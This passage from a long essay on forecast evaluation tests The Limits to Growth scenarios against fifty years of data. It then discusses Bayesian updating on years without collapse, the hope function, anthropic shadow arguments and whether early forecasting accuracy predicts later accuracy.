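The rule's one serious gap is that a supporter could follow it for ever. Each time a date passed, she could find some new evidence, admit the miss and choose another date ten years ahead. A single miss means little, but if she made three independent predictions in turn and was 70 per cent sure of each, then by her own estimates the chance of missing all three was less than 3 per cent. The misses therefore have to be counted together. Lakatos allowed scientists to stay with a degenerating programme in the hope that it would recover, provided that they were open about its record.

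Keeping such a record is harder when different people set the dates. Nebel and colleagues did not choose 2015, so it would be unfair to blame them for Turner's mistake, but they cited his earlier comparisons as support for the standard run without discussing the date he had drawn from it. If a good match with the data counts in the model's favour no matter who finds it, a missed date should count against the model on the same basis. We should keep the same record for critics, including the three economists who expected fusion power by 2022.

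If industrial output per head is still rising at the end of 2030, a supporter who wants to move the predicted date of collapse to 2040 will need a reason for the delay that doesn't depend on knowing the collapse hasn't happened. She will also have to acknowledge two missed dates, 2015 and 2030.

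## What fifty years of data can tell apart

A supporter must concede two missed dates but can still argue that the standard run matched most of the record for decades. Several researchers have measured how close the match is, but a close match supports a scenario only if rival scenarios fit the data less well.

Suppose two bus routes share their first ten stops and then divide. A passenger who forgot to look at the route number finds that the first nine stops match the map of route A. They also match the map of route B, so she still doesn't know which bus she is on.

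Discriminating evidence means observations that are more probable under one hypothesis than under another. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if hypothesis A is true, divided by its probability if hypothesis B is true. It shows how far the evidence should move someone's odds on A against B:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | A) / P(evidence | B)

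After nine stops the likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds are unchanged. If the bus then turns left, and only route A turns left, it must be on route A.

### Thirty years and three scenarios

*A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (Turner, 2008) was the first full comparison. It compared three scenarios from the original model (the standard run, comprehensive technology and the stabilized world) with data for 1970 to 2000. World3's variables are so broad that Turner had to use proxies for several of them. The table gives the percentage difference between each scenario and the data in 2000, with positive numbers where the scenario was too high.

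| Variable | Data | Standard run | Comprehensive technology | Stabilized world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | UN estimates | 0 | 0 | −25 |
| Birth rate | UN estimates | 15 | 5 | −30 |
| Death rate | UN estimates | 40 | −10 | 0 |
| Food per head | Calories supplied | −5 | 100 | 25 |
| Industrial output per head | UN production index | 5 | 35 | 10 |
| Services per head | Electricity use and literacy | −5 to 30 | 35 to 80 | 45 to 90 |
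| Resources remaining | Fossil fuels, low and high estimates | −25 to −5 | 0 to 30 | −10 to 20 |
| Pollution | Carbon dioxide above its 1900 level | 15 | −55 | −55 |

Turner treated differences of up to 20 per cent as within the uncertainty of the data and the model, and by that measure the standard run clearly did best. It did less well on how fast each variable was changing in 2000, where he allowed differences of up to 50 per cent. Population, births, food and industry were within that limit, but deaths, resources and pollution were not. The perfect score for population was also partly luck, because births and deaths were both too high in the model and the two errors cancelled out.

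These data do distinguish between the scenarios. Food per head in the comprehensive-technology run was twice the real figure, a gap that would be very unlikely if the world had been on that path. But both of the scenarios that fit worse assume sweeping measures that governments did not take, so a match would have been strange. Turner acknowledged that he was testing the scenarios as much as the model. His result is good evidence that the world carried on much as before, which is the condition of the book's warning, but much weaker evidence that a collapse follows.

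Turner did not include BAU2, the rival scenario that could have tested that step. Even if he had, the data to 2000 could hardly have distinguished it from the standard run. By his figures, the standard run still had a little over 70 per cent of its original resources in 2000. Extraction in World3 needs little capital until about half are gone, so doubling the initial stock, as BAU2 does, would have made almost no difference to industry, food or population by then.

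The two scenarios differ from the start in the fraction of resources remaining, but nobody can measure that fraction precisely enough to tell them apart. Turner counted only fossil fuels and treated metals as unlimited. His estimates of the original stock ranged from 60,000 to 150,000 exajoules of energy, a factor of two and a half, while BAU2 and the standard run differ by a factor of two.

Turner argued that a serious flaw in one part of World3 would spread through its many connections and spoil the match with the data elsewhere. That is a fair defence of the equations that drive growth, but not of those that have had little effect so far. In the model, for example, pollution at 40 times its 1970 level shortens life by 10 per cent. By 2000 pollution had reached only two or three times its 1970 level, where the assumed effect is tiny, so the record could look the same whether the assumption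 is right or badly wrong. Turner accepted that full confirmation would require either a collapse or independent evidence that the model's thresholds are accurate.

In *On the Cusp of Global Collapse?* (2012), Turner extended the comparison to forty years and concluded that the data still confirmed the standard run. His 2014 paper repeated the finding with figures up to 2010. By then carbon dioxide was rising somewhat more slowly than pollution in the model. Turner also found that his low estimate of resources was closest to the standard run, which collapses early, while his high estimate matched comprehensive technology, which collapses late. Choosing between the two scenarios therefore depended on which geologists' estimates one accepted.

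### Four scenarios that had barely separated

Herrington seemed to reverse Turner's result. In the version submitted to the journal, *Update to limits to growth* compares ten variables with four scenarios, including BAU2. It uses the 2004 edition of the model, which includes measures of welfare and ecological footprint. For some other variables, Herrington had better proxies than Turner, such as an education index, and she added plastic production as a second measure of pollution.

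She counted a scenario as the closest fit for a variable if it did better than the others and at least one proxy passed two tests. The first allowed an error of up to 20 per cent in the latest value and up to 50 per cent in its recent rate of change. The second allowed an average error of up to 20 per cent over the whole period, which for most variables began in 1990. When scenarios tied, she counted each of them. Comprehensive technology came closest seven times, BAU2 six times, the standard run four times and the stabilized world three times.

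The errors in the latest values, again in per cent, suggest a more mundane explanation than that the world left the standard run some time after Turner's study.

| Variable | Standard run | BAU2 | Comprehensive technology | Stabilized world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | −6 | −5 | −5 | −11 |
| Death rate | 12 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Food per head | −15 | −14 | −12 | −10 |
| Human welfare | −4 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
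| Ecological footprint | 15 | 19 | 18 | 13 |
| Pollution (closer proxy) | −20 | −20 | −20 | −19 |

The four scenarios are almost the same over the period Herrington's data cover. In the 1972 book, the rival policies start in 1975, so Turner had 25 years of data in which the runs could diverge. In Herrington's version of the stabilized world, the policies start in 2002. She writes that in several cases the scenarios do not diverge significantly until 2020, about when her data end, and that BAU2 and comprehensive technology in particular stay together until then.

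A rough calculation shows that such differences are weak evidence. Suppose that errors in a model this coarse follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 per cent. BAU2's miss of 5 per cent on population is then only about 1.06 times as probable as the standard run's miss of 6 per cent. Someone who had thought the two scenarios equally likely should therefore raise the probability of BAU2 from 50 to just over 51 per cent. The same comparison with the stabilized world, which missed by 11 per cent, gives a ratio of 1.6 and would raise BAU2 from 50 to 62 per cent. The ratios for ten variables cannot be multiplied together as if they were independent, because each variable in World3 helps to determine the others.

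Herrington's choice of proxy affected the error more than her choice of scenario. For resources remaining, the error ranged from −15 to +15 per cent depending on the estimate she used, but switching scenarios changed it by at most one percentage point. One of her pollution proxies gave an error of about −20 per cent and the other about +60 per cent, whichever scenario she chose.

The scenarios' values were so close that the recent rate of change usually decided which one fitted best, and Herrington warns that a year or two of new data can alter that rate. Comprehensive technology was the best fit for welfare because its rate of change was off by 40 per cent, which was within her limit, while BAU2's was off by 62 per cent. If BAU2's had also been within the limit, the two scenarios would have tied at seven. The standard run had the smallest errors on industrial output per head.

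Her treatment of resources also seems to remove the difference that defines BAU2, which is a resource stock twice as large as the standard run's. She gives both scenarios the same curve because both stocks are set to 1 in 1900, but taking the same amount from the larger stock should leave a larger fraction of it.

The study's clearest result concerns food per head. In all four scenarios it was already falling in the latest years of the comparison, while the actual supply of calories was still rising. This error counts against this version of the model, but it doesn't help distinguish between the scenarios because they all share it.

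Herrington called her findings inconclusive on whether a collapse was coming, because the decline is steep in BAU2 and moderate in comprehensive technology, the two scenarios that best fit the data. She said more firmly that growth would halt within a decade or so. That happens in both scenarios, but none of the four she compared had growth continuing.

### Refitting the model

Nebel and colleagues refitted the model rather than only comparing old runs with new data. They used a computer to adjust 35 parameters of the 2004 version of World3 until its output came as close as possible to eight data series for the last fifty years (thirty for services). In each round, the program tried a range of values for every parameter, kept the set with the smallest error and started the next round from it.

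To measure the error, they squared the gap between model and data in each year, averaged the squares, took the square root and divided by the average of the data:

error = √(Σ(*M* − *D*)² / *N*) ÷ (Σ*D* / *N*)

Here *M* is the model's value, *D* is the real one and *N* is the number of years. If the data average 100 and the model is off by 10 every year, the error is 0.1. The total is an average of the eight errors, with more weight given to data judged more accurate.

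| Series | Weight | Recalibrated run | Standard run | BAU2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1.0 | 0.018 | 0.021 | 0.024 |
| Industrial output | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.806 | 1.546 |
| Food per head | 0.7 | 1.108 | 1.059 | 0.991 |
| Pollution | 0.5 | 0.337 | 0.675 | 0.387 |
| Resources | 0.5 | 0.757 | 0.703 | 0.873 |
| Services per head | 0.5 | 0.619 | 0.929 | 1.010 |
| Human welfare | 0.7 | 0.178 | 0.089 | 0.112 |
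| Ecological footprint | 0.7 | 0.343 | 0.462 | 0.334 |
| **Total** | | **0.2719** | **0.3318** | **0.3474** |

(Applying the stated weights to the eight errors gives slightly higher totals, of about 0.281, 0.338 and 0.367, in the same order.)

The recalibrated run has an 18 per cent smaller total error than the standard run. But it fits worse on food, resources and welfare, and the error on welfare doubles. The program still selected this run because larger improvements on industry, pollution and services outweighed those losses.

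The errors are also hard to compare. The formula compares levels for population, welfare and the footprint, but yearly growth rates for the other five series, whose units differ from the model's. If real output grows by 3 per cent in a year and the model's by 1.5, the error is 0.5, although the levels have moved apart by only 1.5 per cent. Food therefore makes up about a third of the recalibrated run's total error and population less than a hundredth, even though population has the largest weight.

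The standard run's lead over BAU2 comes entirely from industrial output. Without that series, and with the same weights, BAU2 fits better. It may be reasonable to let industrial output decide between them, since it is the variable that turns first, but a lead that depends on one series out of eight is narrow. Nebel and colleagues say that the data fit best somewhere between the two scenarios.

Refitting is meant to reduce a model's error, so the smaller error is not evidence for the model. The search also had a great deal of freedom. Turner describes curves of this kind as roughly quadratic, and three numbers determine a quadratic. About 24 numbers can therefore describe eight such curves, fewer than the 35 parameters available to match them. A stricter test would be to fit the model to the years up to 2000 and then see how well it predicted the next twenty. Nebel and colleagues used all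 the years for fitting, which left none for testing.

Some of the fitted values suggest that the program was compensating for faults elsewhere. The fraction of working-age people in the labour force was 1.02, which would mean more workers than people of working age. The delay before pollution takes effect rose from 20 years to 116, which moved the pollution peak about half a century later. Nebel and colleagues suspect that carbon dioxide is a poor proxy for pollution in general.

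The largest change they report is in the lifetime of industrial capital, from 2 years to 15.24. The starting figure is doubtful because World3's default is usually given as 14 years, which would make the change about 9 per cent rather than the 662 per cent they list. They also write elsewhere in the paper that the parameters for capital changed little.

The most informative result concerns the stock of resources, because its size determines whether the model collapses from shortage or from pollution. The main recalibration put the stock 30 per cent above the standard run's figure. When the search started from the standard run's figure, it ended slightly below it. When the search started from double that figure, it ended between the two. If the data had determined the stock, the search should have given much the same answer each time.

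Every one of these fits still ended in overshoot and collapse, which Nebel and colleagues take as a sign that the result is robust. But they warn that the timing of the peak is unreliable, and they write that the model's relationships hold only for the "rising edge" of the curves, since people would rearrange the economy once a collapse began. All the data come from the rising edge too, so the fit can show how well World3 describes growth. People want to know when growth ends and what happens next, but to predict that, Nebel and colleagues had to rely on parts of the model that the data had not tested.

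### Castro's objection

The Argentine modeller Rodrigo Castro made a related objection in 2012, later in the same volume of the journal *GAIA* as Turner's update. His paper's title calls arguments that global collapse is imminent premature when they are based on simulation models. According to Turner, the dispute was about how sensitive World3 is to small changes in its parameters.

In the critics' best-known example, from 1976, Pieter Vermeulen and his colleague de Jongh changed three industrial parameters by 10 per cent each, starting in 1975, and reported that this averted the population collapse. In a 2013 reply, Turner repeated the experiment and found that the changes only delayed the collapse. Industrial output per head stayed level for decades and then fell, so in his view the critics had unwittingly reproduced part of the "stabilized world" scenario, in which people restrain their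 consumption.

This is a good answer to the claim that adjusting a few numbers in World3 removes the collapse, but not to Castro, whose title is about imminence. If changes of 10 per cent can keep industry steady for decades before it falls, the model cannot show that a collapse is close.

Turner also argued that an oversensitive model could not have matched forty years of data. Heath, Stappenbelt and Ros (2019) offer a way to examine this claim in *Uncertainty analysis of the Limits to Growth model*. They simulated the standard run a million times, each time drawing every parameter at random from a range that reflected how much data the original team had for it. The standard deviation was 15 to 20 per cent where the team had relied on intuition or a single source.

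In more than 95 per cent of runs, the curves had nearly the same shape as in the standard run, but the population figures varied widely. By 2030, the middle 90 per cent of runs covered a range of 3.76 billion people, in a model whose population peaks at about 7 billion. A few runs, including two in a sample of 100 that the researchers plotted, had no sudden fall in population before 2100.

Heath and colleagues probably overstate the uncertainty, because they kept runs that did not match the historical record. Turner is right that matching several series at once rules out many combinations of parameters. A more informative test would keep only the runs that match the data to 2020 and measure how far they spread afterwards. A narrow spread would support Turner, while a wide one would support Castro, because equally good matches with the past would then lead to very different dates for the downturn.

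Even a narrow spread of results would be weak evidence about whether a collapse will happen in the real world. Heath and colleagues point out that World3 has no separate stock of renewable resources, which makes a collapse nearly certain within the model. Running the same equations a million times doesn't correct that omission.

### A line drawn with a ruler

Past data that match a model with feedback loops, delays and limits may also match a much simpler one. Heath and colleagues note that an exponential curve fitted to population and industrial output so far would agree well with both, without explaining either.

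Comparing World3 with a curve fitted to the data afterwards is a little unfair, because Meadows and colleagues published their projection in advance. A fairer comparison is with a projection someone could have made at the time, such as extending the 1970 growth rate. At 2.1 per cent a year, population would have reached 6.7 billion in 2000, about half a billion too many. On that test, the standard run deserves credit for projecting that the growth rate would fall.

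Over the whole period since 1970, a straight line has predicted world population at least as well as the model's standard run. The world gained about 76 million people in 1970. Adding 76 million every year gives 5.9 billion in 2000 and 7.9 billion in 2026, each 4 or 5 per cent below the real figure. The standard run was almost exact in 2000, but by 2017, according to Heath and colleagues, the real population was about 11 per cent higher than the run had projected.

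Growth ends in World3's standard run and continues in a straight-line extrapolation, but both rise until the years when the standard run turns, so the likelihood ratio between them stays near 1 until then. World3 matched eight variables and gives a reason why food and industry move together. Extrapolating each variable separately would be clumsy, would get some of them wrong, and would not explain that link. But the explanation makes little difference to the match as long as all the curves are rising.

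### What the record supports, and what to measure next

Some verdicts are already fair. The standard run described the growth of 1970 to 2000 well, apart from the death rate, and much better than the 1972 scenarios in which the world changes its policies. The world has not followed the stabilized path. Someone could have said both in 2008, but it was premature to say that the standard run's collapse was on course, because BAU2 would have matched those thirty years about as well.

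The data have only recently begun to separate the standard run from BAU2. Industrial output has kept rising since 2015, which is more likely under BAU2 or comprehensive technology than under the standard run. Heath and colleagues also found that the world had used up its fossil fuels considerably more slowly than the standard run implies. Both findings favour the scenarios in which decline starts later, but they don't favour a later collapse over no collapse.

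Industrial output per head will remain the most useful single series over the next ten to fifteen years, preferably averaged over several years to limit the effect of any one recession. If it is still rising in the late 2030s, the standard run and its recalibrated version will be very hard to defend, even with any reasonable allowance for timing. Output per head should begin to fall by about then in BAU2 and in about 2040 in the comprehensive technology scenario, so this series alone will not distinguish those two for some time.

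A fall in output would not be enough to confirm the standard run, since a war or a debt crisis could also cause one. In the model, output falls because extraction takes up more and more capital, so statisticians could track the share of world investment that goes into mines, wells and refineries. Turner suggests tracking the energy that producers obtain for each unit of energy they use. On his low estimate of resources, the added burden of extraction should start to be noticeable in about 2030. If output fell without extraction taking up more capital, the standard run would have predicted the fall correctly but been wrong about its cause.

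Yearly emissions are the best way to tell the comprehensive technology scenario from BAU2. According to Herrington, the technology scenario requires pollution emissions to fall 10 per cent below their 2000 level by 2020 and 48 per cent below it by 2040. Global carbon dioxide emissions were still rising when she wrote, so on this measure the world had already departed from an assumption of the scenario that fitted best in her count. Her comparison did not show this because she used the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, which responds slowly to changes in emissions. The test for BAU2 is whether pollution starts to reduce harvests from land that farmers otherwise look after well.

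A rise in the crude death rate, or deaths per thousand people, is easy to misread. The rate begins to climb at around this time in all three scenarios that Turner compared, but it also climbs in any healthy population that is growing older. Life expectancy is a better measure because it accounts for age. Similarly, a population peak in 2030 would support the standard run only if it were caused by rising mortality rather than smaller families.

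A plateau in industrial output per head would be the hardest result to interpret. In the stabilized world, output levels off because people have decided they have enough. In the standard run, it could level off for a few years at its peak because industry can no longer replace its machines. The two curves would look alike for a while, but investment figures could distinguish them, since capital would be going into schools and clinics in the stabilized world and into mining ever poorer ores in the standard run.

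## What the absence of a collapse so far shows

No collapse had occurred by October 2026. Some readers conclude from this that *The Limits to Growth* was wrong, and others say it is too early to tell. Who is closer to the truth depends on how likely a collapse was by then if the warning is right.

Let *p* be the probability that someone initially assigns to the warning being right. Let *F*(*t*) be the share of the collapse's probability that falls before date *t* if the warning is right, so that *F* starts at 0 and reaches 1 at the horizon. Assume for now that a collapse is certain if the warning is right and impossible if it is wrong.

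The world can reach date *t* without a collapse in two ways. The warning may be right with the collapse still to come, which has probability *p*(1 − *F*(*t*)), or it may be wrong, which has probability 1 − *p*. The two add up to 1 − *pF*(*t*). The new probability that the warning is right is the first as a share of the total:

new probability = *p*(1 − *F*(*t*)) / (1 − *pF*(*t*))

For someone who started at 0.5, the formula gives these results:

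| Share of the probability already past, *F* | New probability that the warning is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 |

Each period without a collapse multiplies the odds that the warning is right by 1 − *F*, which is the likelihood ratio for that observation.

"Too early to say" is a fair verdict when *F* is near 0, and "refuted" is fair when it is near 1. In between, belief in the warning should fall gradually as *F* rises. When *F* is 0.5, a reader who began at 50 per cent should be at 33 per cent, which is a meaningful drop but does not settle the matter.

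Refusing to change one's mind about the warning until its final date is therefore about as bad as declaring it refuted at the start. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if the warning is right. When *F* is 0.1, the ticket is worth $47, but a critic who thinks the warning is already refuted would give it away. When *F* is 0.9, the ticket is worth $9, but a supporter who won't change her mind before the final date would still pay $50 for it, which is $41 too much.

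### A collapse due mostly between 2020 and 2045

The following dates are illustrative and roughly fit the turning points that people have read off the scenarios, but nobody connected with the book has proposed them. Suppose that, if the warning is right, the collapse has a 2 per cent chance of beginning before 2000 and a 3 per cent chance of beginning between 2000 and 2019. Another 85 per cent is spread evenly over the 25 years from 2020 to 2044, and the last 10 per cent evenly over the 25 years after that. The table shows what three readers should believe if no collapse has begun by the end of each year.

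| End of | *F* | Reader who began at 10% | Reader who began at 50% | Reader who began at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 0.02 | 10% | 49% | 90% |
| 2026 | 0.29 | 7% | 42% | 87% |
| 2050 | 0.92 | 1% | 7% | 41% |

Given these dates, the lack of a collapse by 1999 was almost no evidence against the book. The critics who called it refuted in the 1990s reasoned soundly, but they mistakenly thought it had forecast a collapse before 2000, which would put *F* close to 1.

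By the end of 2026, seven of the 25 years in which the collapse could begin have passed without one, which is some evidence against the warning. A supporter who began at 50 per cent and is still there has ignored that evidence. A critic who has gone from 50 per cent to 10 has given it too much weight, treating seven years as if they were nearly all of the 25.

In 2050 the three readers will still disagree, although they will have seen the same evidence and should all have divided their odds by about 13. The reader who began at 90 per cent can reasonably be at 41 per cent, but only if she had good reasons for the 90. After many years without a collapse, the dispute is again about how credible the model's assumptions were in the first place.

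The table's figures also hold only if the world has carried on as before, which is the warning's condition. If the chance that it has is *c*, and no collapse comes when the condition fails, *F* shrinks to *cF*. With *c* at one half, the middle reader's belief in the forecast should be 35 per cent in 2050 instead of 7. Someone who thinks the condition has probably failed should therefore lower her belief in the conditional forecast only a little. She has no reason to raise it, and she should be less worried about a collapse.

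### The hope function

The same formula describes a search for something that may not be there. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, asked people to imagine looking for a letter that has an 80 per cent chance of being in a desk, where it is equally likely to be in any of eight drawers. With each empty drawer, the probability that the letter is in the desk falls, while the probability that it is in the next drawer rises.

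| Empty drawers so far | Letter is in the desk | Letter is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

Falk and colleagues call these the long-term and short-term hope functions. They give a grimmer example from a novel by Graham Greene, in which a rich man invites six guests to pull crackers from a barrel. Five of the crackers contain cheques, and the sixth may contain a bomb. If the guests start out thinking the chance of a bomb is one in two, they should lower it to one in seven after five safe crackers. Meanwhile, the chance that the next cracker contains a bomb rises from one in twelve to one in seven.

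The same is true of a warning about collapse. On the illustrative dates, a reader who began 50 per cent confident in the warning should be 49 per cent confident at the start of 2020 and, if no collapse has begun, 12 per cent confident at the start of 2044. Over the same period, however, her estimate of the chance that a collapse will begin in the coming year should rise from 1.7 to 3 per cent. A supporter who gets more nervous every year and a critic who gets more confident every year may both be reasoning well, because the supporter is thinking about the risk in the coming year and the critic about whether the warning is right. In 2045, when the most dangerous years are over, the chance for the coming year drops below 0.4 per cent.

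People find this hard. Of the 61 students in the main experiment, 35 saw that the long-term probability falls, but only 12 got both directions right, and none gave correct figures. Two mistakes were especially common. Some students left the long-term probability unchanged, including one who wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" Falk and colleagues suspect that these students were overapplying the rule that earlier coin tosses don't affect later ones. Others subtracted ten percentage points for every empty drawer, which leaves 10% after seven drawers instead of 33%. They forgot that each empty drawer also makes the letter more likely to be in each remaining drawer.

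Supporters make the first mistake when they say that the quiet years prove nothing, and critics make the second when they count every quiet year at full weight. The comparison is only suggestive, because the students were reasoning about desks and buses. Falk and colleagues wondered whether people would reason differently about an event they dread.

It helped to revise the problem so that the desk had ten drawers, two of them locked, which let students see the 20 per cent chance of not finding the letter. A third of a new group then got the figures right, by dividing the number of unlocked drawers still to search by the number of all unopened drawers, including the locked ones. None of them could apply the method to a similar problem about waiting for a bus, perhaps because it is harder to picture an equivalent of the locked drawers when the problem involves time.

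A reader might give even odds to a collapse within 25 years and think each year equally likely. She can draw 25 boxes for those years and 25 more for "no collapse". After seven years without a collapse, she crosses out seven of the first set. That leaves 43 boxes, 18 of them for a collapse, so the probability of a collapse has fallen from 50 to 42 per cent.

### What vagueness should cost

Many people who warn of disaster don't say how long to wait, which makes it hard to judge how much the absence of a collapse counts against them. For example, two forecasts might each start with a 50 per cent chance of being right. One is for a collapse between 2020 and 2045 and the other for a collapse between 2020 and 2220, with every year in each period equally likely. If nothing has happened by 2040, the first forecast's chance of being right should fall to 17 per cent, but the second's only to 47 per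 cent. If there is still no collapse by 2120, the second would have a 33 per cent chance of being right.

A forecaster who really is that uncertain can honestly give a wide range of dates, but doing so makes the warning much weaker. In 2020 the first forecaster could put the chance of collapse within 25 years at 50 per cent, and the second could put it at only 6 per cent. If a collapse did begin in 2030, the first would also deserve more credit, because she had given that year eight times the probability that the second had. Forecasters misuse a wide range if they raise the alarm with a narrow one and then defend the warning with the wide one.

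Some forecasts have no last date. An editor's note to the hope-function chapter quotes a 2012 calculation by Muehlhauser and Salamon about what to conclude from the 56 years without machine intelligence since a founding conference at Dartmouth. They treated each year as the toss of a coin with an unknown bias. If the chance had been 10 per cent a year, a wait that long would have had a probability of only 0.3 per cent. If it had been 1 per cent a year, the wait would have been no surprise. The 56 years were strong evidence against an early arrival but could hardly distinguish an expected wait of 200 years from one of 2 million. A forecaster who gives no timescale can always fall back on a slower rate that the evidence doesn't rule out, but she can then say little about the next few decades.

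A forecaster can also weaken her claim by giving the disaster a low probability. If she warns of a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe by a certain date and the date passes quietly, that is the outcome she thought more likely. A reader who had considered her estimate and a claim of no risk equally likely to be right should lower his confidence in her estimate only from 50 to about 47 per cent. It would be unfair to call her warning refuted, but it would be equally unfair of her to have spoken as if the catastrophe was on its way.

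### Choosing the dates afterwards

A critic may object that a supporter can adjust *F* to get any answer. If no collapse has come by 2050, she can say that most of the probability of collapse always lay after 2050 and keep her belief unchanged.

The remedy is to make forecasters state *F* beforehand. They need only give the dates by which 10, 50 and 90 per cent of the probability will have passed, and anyone can then work out roughly how much a quiet decade should lower a forecaster's probability. A forecaster who later moves her dates has to carry on from her reduced probability. If she began at 50 per cent and her 90 per cent date passes quietly, she starts the second forecast at 9 per cent. If the second 90 per cent date also passes quietly, she is at 1 per cent.

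This advice comes more than fifty years too late for *The Limits to Growth*. The book gives a limit of a hundred years but does not say how the probability is spread over them, so readers now have to reconstruct *F* while knowing what happened. Trying more than one version is one safeguard against hindsight. Spreading the probability evenly from 1972 to 2072 fits the book poorly, since the standard run shows growth continuing into this century, but it is about the harshest test of the warning that the text allows. On that version, a reader who began at 50 per cent should have been at 42 per cent in 1999 and should be at 31 per cent at the end of 2026 and 17 per cent at the end of 2050. The illustrative dates gave 49, 42 and 7 per cent. On either version, it was premature to call the warning refuted in 1999 and it still is in 2026, but reaching the end of 2050 without a collapse would be strong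 evidence against it.

### When nobody would be left to notice

If a forecast of human extinction came true, nobody would be there to record it, so anyone who checks such a forecast will find that it has failed. They may therefore seem to learn nothing from the failure. This apparent problem doesn't affect *The Limits to Growth*, because the collapse it describes would leave billions of people alive, but it matters for any warning that everyone will die.

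*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) gives the best-known version of this worry. The title refers to the part of history that nobody could observe, because its events would have left no observers. In the paper's example, a huge volcanic eruption has a 50 per cent chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving it. Humanity survives an eruption in 5 per cent of possible worlds, and there is no eruption in another 50 per cent. People will therefore find an eruption in their past in only one of every 11 worlds where they exist. If they take that 9 per cent as the chance of an eruption in the next period, their estimate will be too low by a factor of 5.5. The error grows with the deadliness of the event, and for events that nobody could survive, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based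 probability estimates".

Their 9 per cent is also what the updating formula gives, by the same arithmetic, when *p* is 0.5 and *F* is 0.9. The figure is wrong in the volcano example because the 50 per cent there is a fixed physical chance, which surviving one period does not change. It is right when the formula is applied to a warning, because the 50 per cent then measures how unsure a reader is about the warning, and the passing years can change that.

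People who worry about extinction usually don't know how likely it is and want to estimate it. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that for them long survival is itself evidence that the chance is low. He accepts that survivors will find fewer eruptions in their past than the true chance of an eruption would suggest. But their survival is also evidence that the chance is lower, and in a long record the two effects cancel out. Someone who corrects for the missing eruptions but ignores the evidence from survival will overestimate the danger.

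The opposing intuition comes from cases like that of a fisherwoman who catches only large fish because her net has six-inch holes. She can't learn from her catch how many small fish are in the pond. Thomas replies that the size of the holes normally doesn't depend on the fish, whereas the existence of people depends heavily on how often volcanoes have wiped everyone out. He imagines Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars, who know all the same facts about the Earth's past. Only Jill could have watched life on Earth end, but this doesn't change what those facts are evidence for. So if Jill may conclude from them that deadly eruptions are rare, Jack may too.

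Greene's party illustrates the same point if the bomb is big enough to kill everyone there. No guest could then live to report an explosion, but after five safe crackers the guests should still think a bomb less likely than they did at the start. A neighbour watching over the wall would lower her estimate by the same amount. Jonathan Weisberg's *Firing squads and fine-tuning* (2005) defends this kind of reasoning for a prisoner who survives a firing squad. The philosopher Elliott Sober had argued that such evidence suffers from a selection effect. Weisberg thinks Sober's argument rests on a confusion about what the prisoner should treat as background knowledge. If the prisoner takes his survival for granted before he asks what it shows, he can learn nothing from it.

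Thomas concedes that his view rests on a disputed principle about how to reason when the number of observers depends on chance. Jessica Taylor's blog post *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* suggests that the dispute matters less than it seems. Taylor considers the claim that nobody can learn anything from having survived the Cold War, and supposes that the risk of extinction was either 99 per cent or 10 per cent, with both equally likely beforehand. Under one standard rule, people should reason as if they were picked at random from the inhabitants of their own world. Under its main rival, they should also give extra weight to worlds with more people. The two rules often disagree, but here both give odds of 90 to 1 in favour of the lower risk. Ordinary updating gives the same odds, since the chance of survival was 90 per cent under the lower risk and 1 per cent under the higher. The rules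 agree because all the worlds still possible after the Cold War have the same number of people.

An extinction forecast should therefore lose credibility as its dates pass, at the same rate as any other forecast. But its author can never gain credibility from the outcome, because no one would be left to credit them. Anyone who waits for one such forecast to come true before taking the next one seriously will never take any of them seriously, however large the risk. Supporting evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the soundness of the assumptions or smaller disasters that leave witnesses. For asteroids, Ćirković and colleagues suggest extrapolating from smaller craters and comparing the Earth with other bodies in the solar system.

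Survival is also evidence only about dangers that people have been exposed to. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years. By a calculation that Thomas defends, this favors a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 100 million over a risk of about 1 in 14,000 by a factor of a million. That is reassuring about volcanoes and asteroids, which have been a threat all along. For a five-year-old technology, *F* covers only those five years. If its builders expect it to become dangerous only when it is much more powerful, *F* may still be close to zero.

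## Whether early accuracy predicts later accuracy

Uneventful years are weak evidence against a warning when most of the period it warns about is still to come. People who want to judge it sooner often look at the forecaster's record. They trust her claim about the next fifty years if her claims about the next few came true, and dismiss it if those failed.

An accurate early prediction supports a forecaster's later one only if the same mechanism drives both outcomes, both predictions require the same skill, and a poor forecaster would probably have got the early one wrong. A surveyor might correctly predict that a house will stay dry this winter, and also predict that its foundations will crack within forty years. The buyer learns very little about the foundations from the dry winter, because roofs and foundations fail from different causes, judging a roof takes different knowledge from judging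 clay soil, and most houses stay dry in most winters.

Climate projections come close to meeting the requirement that the same mechanism drive both early and later results, since the same physics warms the planet throughout. The standard run of *The Limits to Growth* does not, because its match with the data up to 2000 hardly tested the resource extraction costs that cause the model's later collapse.

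The difficulty of the early questions affects hits and misses differently. In an invented example, a reader initially thinks a forecaster has a 50% chance of being skilled.

| Early question | Skilled forecasters get it right | Unskilled forecasters get it right | Chance she is skilled, after a hit | Chance she is skilled, after a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| Hard | 40% | 10% | 80% | 40% |

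Getting an easy question right is little evidence of a forecaster's skill, but getting it wrong is real evidence against it. A correct answer to a hard question is stronger evidence than a wrong one. Anyone who dismisses a long-range warning because an early claim failed should therefore show that a competent forecaster would have got that claim right.

### Why old forecasts are hard to score

The obvious way to test the inference is to collect old long-range forecasts and see who was right. Luke Muehlhauser tried this for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and reports in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* (2019) that he learned little of value.

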